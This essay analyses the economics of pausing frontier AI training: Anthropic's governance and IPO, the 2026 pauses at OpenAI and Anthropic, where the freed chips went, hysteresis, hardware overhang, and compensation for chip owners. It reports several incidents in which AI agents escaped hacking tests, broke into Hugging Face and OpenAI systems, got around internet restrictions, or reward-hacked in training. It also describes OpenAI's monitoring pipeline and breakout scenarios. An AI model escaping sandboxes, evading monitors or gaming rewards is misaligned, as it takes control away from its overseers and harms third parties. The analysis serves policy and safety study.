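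Ordinary shareholders can't force Anthropic to keep going. According to Anthropic's prospectus, a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation also lets the directors accept a halt that costs shareholders money.

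Thezvi doubts that the trust would stop dangerous work. He describes it as a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety, and says that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The founders will therefore probably decide whether to stop such work, as long as enough of them stay.

The founders' votes protect them from other shareholders, but they too would lose a great deal if the share price fell. They own about 10 percent of the company, and their stakes were worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The 76 percent fall in the example would cost them about $114 billion. They couldn't avoid the loss by selling first, because lock-up rules bar them from selling most of their shares for up to a year after the listing.

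Investors can still sell their shares or refuse to buy more. That would matter little at first, because Anthropic has enough cash for its near-term commitments, but more as payments for new capacity came due. Investors pay attention to who controls the company. In a June note, PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0 and expected the score to fall between 5.5 and 8.5 once the prospectus was published, the widest range of any factor it scored.

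Founder control also makes a halt harder for outsiders to predict. If investors thought there was a 10 percent chance of a permanent industry-wide halt, the company in the example would be worth about 924 instead of 1,000. A company that said in advance when it would halt would probably sell its shares for less, but its investors would lose less if it later halted.

### The pauses of 2026 and the stock market

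OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 and again in September. It had no listed shares, but Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, wrote that it was hard not to imagine a strong market reaction if OpenAI had been a public company. He noted that OpenAI's new monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the inference computing it covered.

The two-week delay wouldn't justify a strong reaction by itself, since it cost 0.3 percent in the example, less than many shares move on an ordinary day. But investors would also consider what a pause implied about the future. OpenAI said that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Shareholders who believed this would expect more pauses and higher safety costs, and might worry that customers would leave for a rival. OpenAI's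 largest planned training run also stayed on hold with no announced end date, and an open-ended delay is harder to value than a two-week pause.

The valuation investors discussed for Anthropic is the closest thing to a market test. Shareholders were suggesting $2 trillion in mid-August, and the company was still seeking that valuation at the end of September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). By then OpenAI had paused twice and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for an industry-wide slowdown, but neither the pauses nor his call seems to have reduced the valuation.

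The figure fell to about $1.5 trillion in October, after Anthropic told investors that its quarterly revenue growth had slowed from 145 percent to 45 percent. Saini and Wang, in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, report that the fall took about a week. Stocks worldwide were also falling as investors questioned the use of debt to pay for data centers. Thezvi says that Anthropic's estimated value on prediction markets fell by only about 4 percent on the revenue news, which traders had partly anticipated. The news may therefore explain much less than the full 25 percent fall, but investors clearly cared about growth.

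Anthropic's steady valuation during the pauses doesn't mean that a halt would cost little. A pause at OpenAI could send customers to Anthropic, and investors may not have expected the slowdown Amodei wanted. The valuations were also rough figures from private conversations, not prices at which many people traded.

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed at just over $97, 17 percent above the offer price, on a day when US stock indexes reached seven-month lows, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Despite the pauses and a prospectus full of warnings, the company raised more than $107 billion, including $26 billion from seven companies that supply or invest in AI: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC.

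The first-day price is weaker evidence of what investors thought about a halt. An analyst at the research firm IPOX told Khaleej Times that some buyers may just not have wanted to miss a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company. Another firm, Intropic, estimated that index funds, which follow fixed rules, would buy up to 30 percent of the offered shares by the end of the year. Suppliers had their own reason to invest, since Anthropic will spend much of its money on their products.

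Suppliers' share prices would be no easier to interpret. When one developer pauses, its contracts usually require it to keep paying, so its suppliers lose little immediately. A supplier's shares could also fall that day because of interest rates or worries about debt. If investors had already allowed for some chance of a halt, the fall would understate the loss.

Saini and Wang attribute the October sell-off to investors' doubts that trillions of dollars of data centers, chips and computing capacity would earn returns fast enough, and say that higher borrowing costs made investors more cautious. If investors think a company is spending too much, a halt that let it cancel future purchases could raise its share price. Anthropic couldn't gain much this way because it can't cancel most of its commitments. A cloud company that buys its own chips each year would have more freedom to cancel.

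Lenders would have less to lose from a halt than shareholders would. A lender receives a fixed payment however fast the company grows, so it mainly needs existing income to cover the debt. In the example, the company would still be worth 238 after a permanent industry-wide halt, so a lender owed 100 would probably get its money back. Lending to a company with large debts or many years of purchase commitments would be riskier.

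OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, and in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would not go public in 2026. He cited safety and called even a 10 percent risk of AI causing human extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable", according to Saini and Wang. But Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that OpenAI is waiting until 2027 to see how the market receives Anthropic, and other companies had also delayed listings because of market volatility. Whatever the reason for the delay, OpenAI has no public share price that could fall the same day if it paused training.

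Share prices are also a poor guide to whether the risk of extinction justifies a halt. Thezvi remarks that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically. An investor who fears that outcome can't profit from predicting it, so the shares may fall too little to reflect the danger. Smaller failures do affect prices. Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate question for investors was what "model misbehavior" meant for Anthropic's ability to grow. A short halt that fixed such a problem could therefore be good for shareholders.

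### Reassuring investors that chips have other uses

Companies also justify buying more chips by arguing that they can be reused. Nvidia and CoreWeave answered doubts about AI spending by saying that customers still want older chips, and SpaceX could show investors that two rival AI developers were renting its spare capacity. A company with a large advertising business, such as Meta, can make the broader argument that if its AI models disappoint, it can use the same chips to rank posts and choose ads.

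Whether this makes a halt easier depends on how much more the companies build. Suppose a site costs 100 and would earn 150 if AI demand grows as hoped, which happens with probability p. Otherwise it would earn A in other work. Building pays if:

p × 150 + (1 − p) × A > 100

The company should build only if p is above 62 percent when A is 20, or above 38 percent when A is 70, so more sites are worth building at the higher A. Once a site exists and demand has grown, halting it costs 130 if A is 20 and 80 if A is 70. But if the higher A leads companies to build more than about 1.6 times as many sites, the total cost of a halt rises.

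Building more sites would also reduce A, because the owners would all be looking for tenants and customers at the same time. The reassurance may therefore hold for one company but not for the whole industry. It can also increase borrowing, since lenders will lend more against equipment they think they can resell, and more debt makes risk-shifting more likely.

The reassurance also concerns a different situation from a safety halt. Investors want to know what happens if AI earns less than expected, in which case V is low and the company would willingly move its chips to other uses. A government is more likely to order a halt when models have become very capable, and V would then be high. A might be high too, because customers would want the existing models, but V − A could still be very large. Being able to use its chips for advertising would not compensate Meta's shareholders for the profits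 they expected from a much more capable model.

A government that wanted a halt could still use this reassurance, because executives who have told investors that surplus chips have good uses would find it hard to argue that a halt would leave those chips worthless. They could object to the lost profits instead, which is the stronger objection.

Anthropic is less able to offer this kind of reassurance. It told investors that "substantially all of our revenue" came from its AI tools, so it has no advertising or general cloud business that could take over its chips. It would have to use spare capacity to serve more users with its existing models or find someone else to use it.

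## What happened to the compute in the 2026 training pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their AI training for safety reasons in the summer of 2026, although both had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing capacity. The pauses are the closest thing to a test of whether such commitments prevent a company from stopping. No pause covered more than one company's most capable models, and most lasted weeks at most, so they test only the narrower kinds of halt. OpenAI published figures on where some of its chips went.

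### OpenAI's pauses from July to October

In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had also compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service that ran isolated software environments for training and later restored it with more restrictions, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

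OpenAI also paused some inference in its research clusters. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the pause covered frontier models in any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. The company restored a limited way to execute code fairly quickly, then reviewed the other work case by case. The pause also delayed reinforcement learning, which relies on inference and often has models write and run code.

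OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that other research and work on customer products continued, and that OpenAI had never paused development over safety before. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, but Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates it to July, so it had probably ended before investors heard about it.

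On 7 August, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra, its next flagship model, might be dangerous enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in its safety rules. It moved Astra into its most secure research environments, and many Astra jobs had to wait until engineers had adapted them. OpenAI gave priority to safety work and alignment research, which aims to make models behave as intended.

OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run also stayed on hold while smaller runs tested the safeguards. It restarted on 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September, when OpenAI said it expected to release Astra soon.

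On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI later said it had resumed "internal inference", which suggests that customers kept their access, although the wording of the pause covers their use too.

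During its training pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, so some of its compute went into security testing. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts the 11 days from the day of the incident. Condon dates the decision to pause to 25 September, so the wider stop may have lasted only six days.

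The table also includes Anthropic's pause.

| Company and dates | What stopped | What kept running |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from 20 July | Frontier-model inference in research that could run code or use tools able to reach the internet | Inference without those abilities |
| OpenAI, two weeks, probably from late July | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Other research and customer products |
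| OpenAI, from 7 August | Astra work that didn't meet the strictest security rules | Astra work that did, and work on other models |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| OpenAI, late September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models | Less capable models and, probably, customers' use |
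| Anthropic, several weeks in August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Other reinforcement learning and customer products |

### Where OpenAI's chips went

OpenAI reported that in the week after it restricted Astra, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work it analyzed fell by 59.2 percent, while the number allocated to other models rose by 17.2 percent. The increase offset about 85 percent of the fall.

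These percentages are enough to work out how the GPUs were divided. If Astra-class models had 100 GPUs before the restriction, they lost 59 and the other models gained 50. Since 50 was a 17.2 percent increase, the other models must have had about 293 to begin with.

| | Before 7 August | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 100 | 41 |
| Other models | 293 | 343 |
| Total | 393 | 384 |

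Astra-class work fell from about 25 percent of the total to 11 percent, while the total fell by only 2 percent. OpenAI concluded that computing under new controls "remains valuable and flexible". It added that researchers reported finding other uses for computing they could no longer use on Astra.

The figures are good evidence that OpenAI could quickly move the chips to other work, but they don't measure how much that work was worth. OpenAI presumably valued it less than Astra, since it would have kept the chips there if it could. An allocated GPU may also run far below its computing capacity, as at Colossus 1.

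Some of the increase may not have been a response to the Astra restriction. Teams were still recovering from the July shutdown, so work on other models might have grown that week anyway. The figures also cover only reinforcement learning, so the GPUs missing from the total could have been idle or could have moved to customer inference or another kind of training.

The July shutdown is a harder case because OpenAI reported a sharp decline in computing for reinforcement learning while teams adapted to the new restrictions, but didn't report what the chips did during that time. Most of the Astra-class experiments between 20 July and 6 August, measured by GPUs, were meant to test security and safety improvements, but this work didn't prevent the decline.

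Chips were probably easier to reassign in August than in July because the August restriction applied to one class of model, while the July shutdown affected a service that many models shared. In August, researchers could move chips to models with less strict security requirements. In July, much of the alternative work needed the same service, so the chips had to wait until engineers secured it. Chips that suit many jobs can therefore be unusable for a while if a halt involves the company's shared software.

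OpenAI's research overall doesn't seem to have slowed much. Among researchers who ran experiments, the number per person reached a record in August 2026, although the company had much more compute than in 2025. Given that record, it seems unlikely that a large share of research chips sat idle all month.

OpenAI gave no figure for idle chips. A useful disclosure would list, for each week before, during and after a pause:

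- how many GPU-hours the company had available, including rented capacity;
- how many went to each use, such as training by model class, safety testing, monitoring and customer inference;
- how busy the allocated chips were, for instance from their power consumption;
- where the jobs that replaced the halted work had stood in the queue for computing.

The first two would show how many chips were idle, and the third would show which chips were allocated but doing little. The queue would give a rough idea of V − A, the value given up by stopping. OpenAI lost little if the replacement jobs had been next in line, and more if it had previously turned them down as not worth the computing.

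### Anthropic's paused training environments

Anthropic paused particular training tasks rather than all of a model's training. In reinforcement learning, an environment is a set of tasks, the software a model uses to attempt them, and the rules for scoring its attempts. Anthropic reported in July that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during hacking tests. It then paused its unreleased models' higher-risk environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026).

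By 31 August, most reinforcement learning had resumed. Some high-risk environments were still on hold pending human review or a better version of a new monitoring tool. Anthropic had also paused and restarted hacking evaluations of unreleased models.

Anthropic gave no figures on chips or costs. A pause of this kind probably frees few chips, because a training run draws its tasks from many environments and can continue on the same chips if Anthropic removes some of them. The model then gets less practice on the removed tasks, which may make it less capable at them.

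Anthropic's heavy spending on short-term computing in the third quarter also suggests that it had few idle chips, since it would have had little reason to pay the higher short-term prices if the pause had idled many of its own chips. However, it may have signed some of the contracts before July.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic interrupted its work in other ways. In February, it found that a model called Mythos Preview was learning to earn rewards without doing the assigned tasks, so it discarded three days of reinforcement learning and resumed from an earlier copy of the model. In April, it froze changes to its environments for about a month and rebuilt the system behind them. It found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments then in use and reinstated those only after fixing them.

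That spring, Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved from training to safeguards and security work, and product teams stopped developing most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. The reassigned staff were useful elsewhere for a few months, although skilled staff can be as specialized as equipment. Anthropic didn't estimate the cost of the delayed features.

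### What the companies said it cost

OpenAI said that meeting the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", without giving an amount. Mia Glaese, who leads its safety and alignment work, said in August that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast.

The only dollar estimate covers the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and excludes engineers' time, idle chips and delays to new models. Forlini reports that experts told Fortune OpenAI probably spent $4 million to $15 million on that computing. At the March 2026 rental price of $2.35 an hour per H100, that would pay for 5,000 to 19,000 H100s for two weeks.

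Delay is probably the largest of these costs. Leaving 100,000 H100s idle for two weeks would waste about $79 million of rent. In the earlier example, a two-week halt cost 0.3 percent of company value. For a company worth $1 trillion, that would be $3 billion, nearly 40 times the rent. Moving the chips to other work would recover much of the rent but very little of the $3 billion.

OpenAI also took on the lasting overhead of monitoring all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol, and all tool-using inference with Astra. Small detectors examine a model's internal activity each time it produces a token and pass possible problems to larger automated systems, which review the model's actions and reasoning. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an urgent alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

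OpenAI estimated the cost at roughly 20 percent of the inference computing it monitors, though this varies a lot between kinds of work. That is different from 20 percent of all its computing. If monitored inference makes up a share m of the company's computing, monitoring adds:

extra computing = 0.2 × m

The monitoring adds 2 percent to the total if m is 10 percent, and 8 percent if m is 40 percent. OpenAI hasn't disclosed m, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, and told a reporter that it wouldn't pass the cost on to customers.

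Monitoring could take more compute away from the work it covers than the pauses did. If monitoring adds 20 percent to the compute that work needs, a company with a fixed number of chips can do 1 / 1.2, or 83 percent, as much of it. Over a year, the loss equals stopping the work for nearly nine weeks. OpenAI's two pauses add up to less than four weeks, even if the second lasted the full 11 days.

Monitoring also reduces the cost of a later halt, because it makes continued training more expensive and so lowers V. The effect is small when the company expects large profits from its next model.

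### How much the pauses reveal about lock-in

OpenAI's pauses are strong evidence against the claim that a company with huge commitments can't afford to stop training. OpenAI had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to AI infrastructure and didn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030, but it paused training twice in three months and said it expected to do so again. Take-or-pay contracts, which cost the same however the chips are used, didn't prevent the pauses.

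The companies also discarded training they had already paid for. OpenAI said it would not resume training the model whose agent got around its internet restrictions, although it believed the training already penalized that behavior correctly. Anthropic discarded three days of work on Mythos Preview. A company influenced by the sunk-cost fallacy would have been reluctant to do either. Both losses may have been small, though, since discarding a run wastes only the computing it has used so far and leaves the chips free for the next one.

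The pauses are much weaker evidence about a long halt, in which a company would lose far more of its value. Nothing OpenAI or Anthropic did in 2026 suggests how they would respond to that larger loss.

Both companies were also short of computing power, so they had other uses for any chips they freed. In the work OpenAI analyzed, Astra-class models used only about a quarter of the GPUs, and other models could absorb most of that capacity. That might not have been possible if the restriction had covered three quarters of the GPUs, and reusing the chips would have been harder still in an industry-wide halt.

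OpenAI also chose when to stop and when to start again, which was a smaller commitment than accepting a halt that someone else could extend. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed" the government of its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's own rules, according to Forlini, had committed it to pausing development at the Critical level, but the company was rewriting those rules at the time.

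Pausing may have helped OpenAI. Several of its senior safety staff had recently left, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have gone without a pause. Another attack by its agents could also have driven away customers or led to stricter regulation. Given these risks, the pause doesn't prove that OpenAI gave up much profit for safety.

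Competition remained a reason to keep pauses short. Four days before OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic argued that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. Axios noted that neither company was stopping and that both were preparing to go public. Freedman said that how long such efforts lasted would depend partly on market pressure.

The pauses didn't lead Anthropic to commit less money. By November, its computing commitments had reached about $900 billion, mostly under contracts it couldn't cancel. It may have thought a long halt unlikely, or expected to need the capacity for customers even if training stopped.

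A pause would be a better test of lock-in if it continued after a rival had released a stronger model, or if the company had run out of other work for its chips. The delay to OpenAI's largest run came closest, because it had no announced end date. But OpenAI restarted the run ten days after announcing the delay, and its other models kept its chips busy in the meantime.

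## Whether redeployed compute keeps a halt in place

In August 2026, OpenAI moved accelerators off its Astra model within a week, and it resumed training after each of its pauses that year. An owner who can cheaply switch chips to other work can usually switch them back cheaply, so reusable equipment, which makes a halt easier to start, may also make it easier to end.

### When owners switch and when they switch back

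In *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, the economist Avinash Dixit (1989) models a firm that can repeatedly enter and leave a market while the price of its product moves at random. Entering and leaving both cost money. Entering also gives up the option to wait for better news, so the firm holds out for a price higher than its running costs plus interest on the entry cost. Once in the market, it tolerates losses for a while because it would have to pay to return. Between the prices that trigger entry and exit, firms neither enter nor leave. Dixit calls this hysteresis and finds it significant even when the sunk costs are small.

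The same reasoning applies to a cluster that can do either training or inference. Suppose it earns a steady 100 a year in inference, while its possible income from training drifts up or down by about 30 percent a year. The interest rate is 9 percent and each switch costs c. The owner moves to inference when training income falls below L and moves back when it rises above H. For these values, Dixit's conditions reduce to:

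(x − 1)³ / (4x² + x + 1) = (100 + 0.09c) / (100 − 0.09c) − 1, where x = H / L

L = 2 × (x² + x + 1) × (100 − 0.09c) / (4x² + x + 1)

| Cost of each switch | Owner moves to inference when training would earn less than | Owner moves back when training would earn more than |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (about a week's income) | 87 | 115 |
| 8 (about a month's income) | 81 | 126 |
| 100 (a year's income) | 59 | 177 |

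Because of the cube in the first formula, halving a small switching cost narrows the gap between the triggers by only about a fifth.

Suppose that training would earn 140 and a government imposes a yearly charge on it. If a switch costs a week's income, any charge above 53 moves the cluster to inference, but the owner goes back to training once the charge falls below 25. If a switch costs a year's income, the charge has to exceed 81, but the government could then abolish it and the owner would stay in inference, because training would have to earn more than 177 to justify switching back. A halt that relies on flexible chips needs a smaller charge, but the government has to keep the charge in place for as long as it wants the halt to last.

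Returning to training probably gets harder the longer a halt lasts, even if the chips themselves could switch back in days. A chip owner who moves to inference signs contracts with customers, as SpaceX did when it leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic with minimum terms that run into 2027. Engineers who trained models find other jobs. New chips bought for inference may come without the expensive network that training needs.

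How long owners expect a halt to last also matters. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, a 1989 paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, found that the gap between the entry and exit triggers tends to widen as sunk costs rise, and that well-entrenched firms are more likely to leave when a change in conditions is more persistent. By that logic, a developer that expects a halt to end within a few months may keep its training teams and clusters ready, which makes an early restart cheaper.

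Dixit's model also leaves out the risk that a rival enters first. If one developer returned to training, its competitors would expect to lose customers and would have a reason to return at lower profits than the table suggests.

### Chips that accumulate during a halt

A long halt could also be followed by a bigger jump in AI capabilities than the one it prevented. If chipmakers kept producing accelerators while nobody trained frontier models, developers would have far more computing power for the first training run afterward. People in AI safety call this surplus a hardware overhang. Sam Altman made a version of the argument in OpenAI's 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He preferred that powerful AI arrive sooner, partly because there would be less surplus computing power and progress would be more gradual. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, also from 2023, the AI researcher Nora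 Belrose used the argument to oppose a pause.

Better algorithms would add to the jump. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The table shows the effective computing power available for training after a two-year halt, relative to the start, assuming that the stock of chips would otherwise double each year.

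| | Chip stock doubles each year | Chip stock stays level |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms improve threefold a year | 36 | 9 |
| Algorithms don't improve | 4 | 1 |

Developers would also have reached 36 after two years without a halt. If chips accumulate during a halt, developers end up no further ahead, but they cover the distance in one step. That is more worrying for someone who expects warning signs to appear in intermediate models than for someone who thinks safety research mainly needs time, since the halt still provides two years of it.

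Three replies weaken the argument. First, a halt would reduce orders for new chips, as in the earlier example where idle training chips covered two and a half years of growth in inference. But this reply fails when a halt is cheapest for owners, because demand for existing models that is strong enough to keep all the old chips busy is also strong enough to pay for new ones.

Second, governments could limit production. Under the MIRI draft, a council initially made up of the United States and China may cap the number of AI chips made each year, leaving room to replace old chips and expand modestly. This would shift part of the cost of a halt to Nvidia, its suppliers and other chipmakers.

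Third, governments could raise the limit on training in stages when they lifted the halt, so that developers couldn't use all their chips at once. That works if governments end the halt on purpose, but if an agreement collapsed because one country broke it, nobody could make the restart gradual.

Scher and colleagues call that danger breakout, an attempt to build superintelligence before others can intervene. They calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the draft's upper limit for a training run. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 H100s could pass the limit in under three hours and complete a run 1,000 times larger in about four months. Real clusters lose some speed coordinating their chips, and an inference cluster might need a better network first, but other governments would probably have months rather than years to respond.

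Scher and colleagues say that if governments decommissioned the existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure. They chose to keep the chips so that people could still use existing AI models, and they are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement would be enough. Their choice gives up some security to spare owners a financial loss, since scrapping the chips would reduce the alternative-use value, A, to zero for every owner.

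### Inference as a part of AI research

Using freed chips to serve existing models seems less safe now that AI agents, which run on inference, do part of the work of developing new models. Serving existing models doesn't make them more capable, but it can help develop new models.

OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a day. Before June, total agent time had been lower than human time. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. The 3.1 figure measures how long agents ran, not what they achieved, although *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as more than three days of research output per human day. More than half of the successful tasks that would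 take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents produced.

Agents of this kind need little computing. If 1,000 researchers each used $2,000 of inference a day for 250 working days, it would cost $500 million a year at the prices customers pay. By comparison, Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing in half a year. Research agents would therefore keep running during a halt that left inference alone, even if they received none of the freed chips. They would be able to run fewer experiments, though, because testing an idea about training usually requires training a model. OpenAI says that computing is a limiting factor for progress and may matter more as other limits ease.

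Peter Hoeschele, who runs OpenAI's Stargate data center team, also describes the boundary between training and inference as disappearing. Asked at an event how OpenAI divides its computing, he said, "Let's stop talking about training versus inference," The Information reported. He said models would ideally run all the time, "constantly going through sampling and training". His remark is good evidence that a company would want chips that can alternate between the two. It is weaker evidence that a regulator couldn't tell them apart, because training changes a model's parameters and inference doesn't, however quickly the same chips switch between them.

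The harder problem is that a company could use inference during a halt to generate a model's attempts at reinforcement learning tasks, score them, and save them for a training run afterward. AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, considers this one of the biggest pitfalls of a pause that still permits inference. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* notes that companies could also train on records of their customers' use, or pay another company to produce the data. It proposes that developers agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside.

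Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that governments would have to control inference as well as training once a model could substantially automate AI development, and that such controls would be more invasive than the ones in their draft. OpenAI's agents don't clearly meet that description, since people still choose the research questions and step in often. But OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, so a halt that restricts only training might work better in 2026 than in 2028.

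### What the chips could do under each proposal

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", the best-known call for slower development. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but it doesn't say how the chips should be used. Fortune (2026) quotes its claim that the world lacks such tools today. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause, and thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reads it as a request to prepare for slowing down later.

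Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps, according to the news agency ANI: independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. None of these steps includes a use for the chips. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote the same month that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until companies shared safety standards. According to Kahn, he also called the need to build defensive systems the strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly, which would be a reason to keep using some chips for training.

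AI Futures Project suggests that companies use the freed computing to earn revenue from inference and to do safety research. Its simplest option is a temporary pause in which companies use their computing only to serve outside customers and leave the rest idle. A longer-lasting option sets minimum shares, for example 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable.

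Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from other research, so companies would have to publish the code and results from the share of compute set aside for safety. A company that used that share to improve its models would be paying for work that its competitors could use too. But too much openness could make the research less useful, because a company wouldn't want to run safety experiments on its secret production methods. AI Futures Project would therefore start with a share of about 5 percent and allow some exceptions.

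About a third of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying and free users. To raise that share to 70 percent without giving more to free users, it would have to devote 2.4 times as much computing to paying customers, compared with the 3.5 times calculated earlier for a complete switch. With a price elasticity of 1.5, prices under the 70 percent rule would fall to 56 percent of their current level.

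A third option would let companies use a model for AI research only after a delay, perhaps nine months from the end of its training. This leaves training and inference alone but delays the use of new models in developing the next ones. AI Futures Project expects this rule to allow faster progress than the minimum shares at lower levels of capability and slower progress at higher levels, where it thinks extra time is more valuable.

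The MIRI draft is stricter and could last for decades. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents it as one example of an agreement to prohibit superintelligence. Owners would keep their chips, but any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared site open to monitoring. Large data centers could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely.

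| Proposal | Training | Inference | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, full pause | No frontier training | All computing, for outside customers | Little beyond what staff can do without the company's chips |
| AI Futures Project, minimum shares | Within the remaining 5 percent | At least 70 percent, for outside customers | At least 25 percent for published safety research |
| AI Futures Project, older models | Allowed | Allowed | AI assistance only from models at least nine months old |
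| MIRI draft | Banned above 10²⁴ operations, monitored above 10²² | Existing models, at monitored sites | Banned if it advances toward superintelligence |

The draft has exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars, so training chips could do more than run chatbots. It bans much research because a limit on computing becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, then in two years a training run at the limit would produce a model that takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train today. That is more than the openly available models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B used.

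Owners could still lose the use of their chips, because they would have to switch off any cluster that inspectors couldn't confirm was doing only permitted work. Inspectors could also require slower connections between chips, so that a cluster could run models but not train large ones. That would reduce what the chips earn but make returning to training more expensive, which in Dixit's model helps to keep the owner in inference.

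### Compensation for owners

Of these proposals, only the MIRI draft mentions compensation, and only briefly. Scher and colleagues note that the US government could bring chips into monitored sites by using its power to take private property for public purposes, and the Constitution requires it to pay for what it takes. They do not estimate the cost. AI Futures Project relies on inference revenue to limit owners' losses.

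An owner who kept the chips might have little claim to compensation under US law. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government owes payment when it physically takes goods, in that case raisins. When the government only restricts how property is used, *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) requires compensation if the rule removes all economic use of land, but the Court added that owners of movable property should expect that regulation might make it worthless. An owner whose chips can still earn money from inference would have a weak case.

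Governments sometimes pay anyway, to reduce opposition. Germany's 2020 law on ending coal power by 2038 promised €4.35 billion to RWE and LEAG, which mine and burn lignite. Operators of hard-coal plants instead competed in auctions by naming the payment they would accept to close. The maximum payment fell over time, and operators that waited too long faced closure without payment. In the first auction, the government agreed to pay €317 million to close about 4.8 gigawatts of capacity, including a plant in Hamburg that had opened only in 2015.

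That is about €66 million per gigawatt, a very low price for a power plant. Many operators accepted it because high carbon costs and cheap gas had made their plants unprofitable, so they gave up little by closing. AI companies would give up much more. If a halt on all frontier training left H100 rents at 30 to 70 percent of their March 2026 level, as estimated earlier, replacing the lost rent would cost about $6,200 to $14,400 per chip each year, or $6 billion to $14 billion for a million H100s. This excludes the profits investors expected from future models.

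An auction would still have some advantages for chips. Owners know better than a government what their equipment could earn elsewhere, and those with the best alternatives would bid lowest. Lenders might also accept a halt more readily if the payments went toward their loans. But chips moved to inference can return to training more easily than a closed coal plant can reopen, so a single payment would do little to keep a halt in place. The government could pay yearly for as long as the owner complied, or pay only for changes that are expensive to undo, such as removing the network that connects a training cluster.

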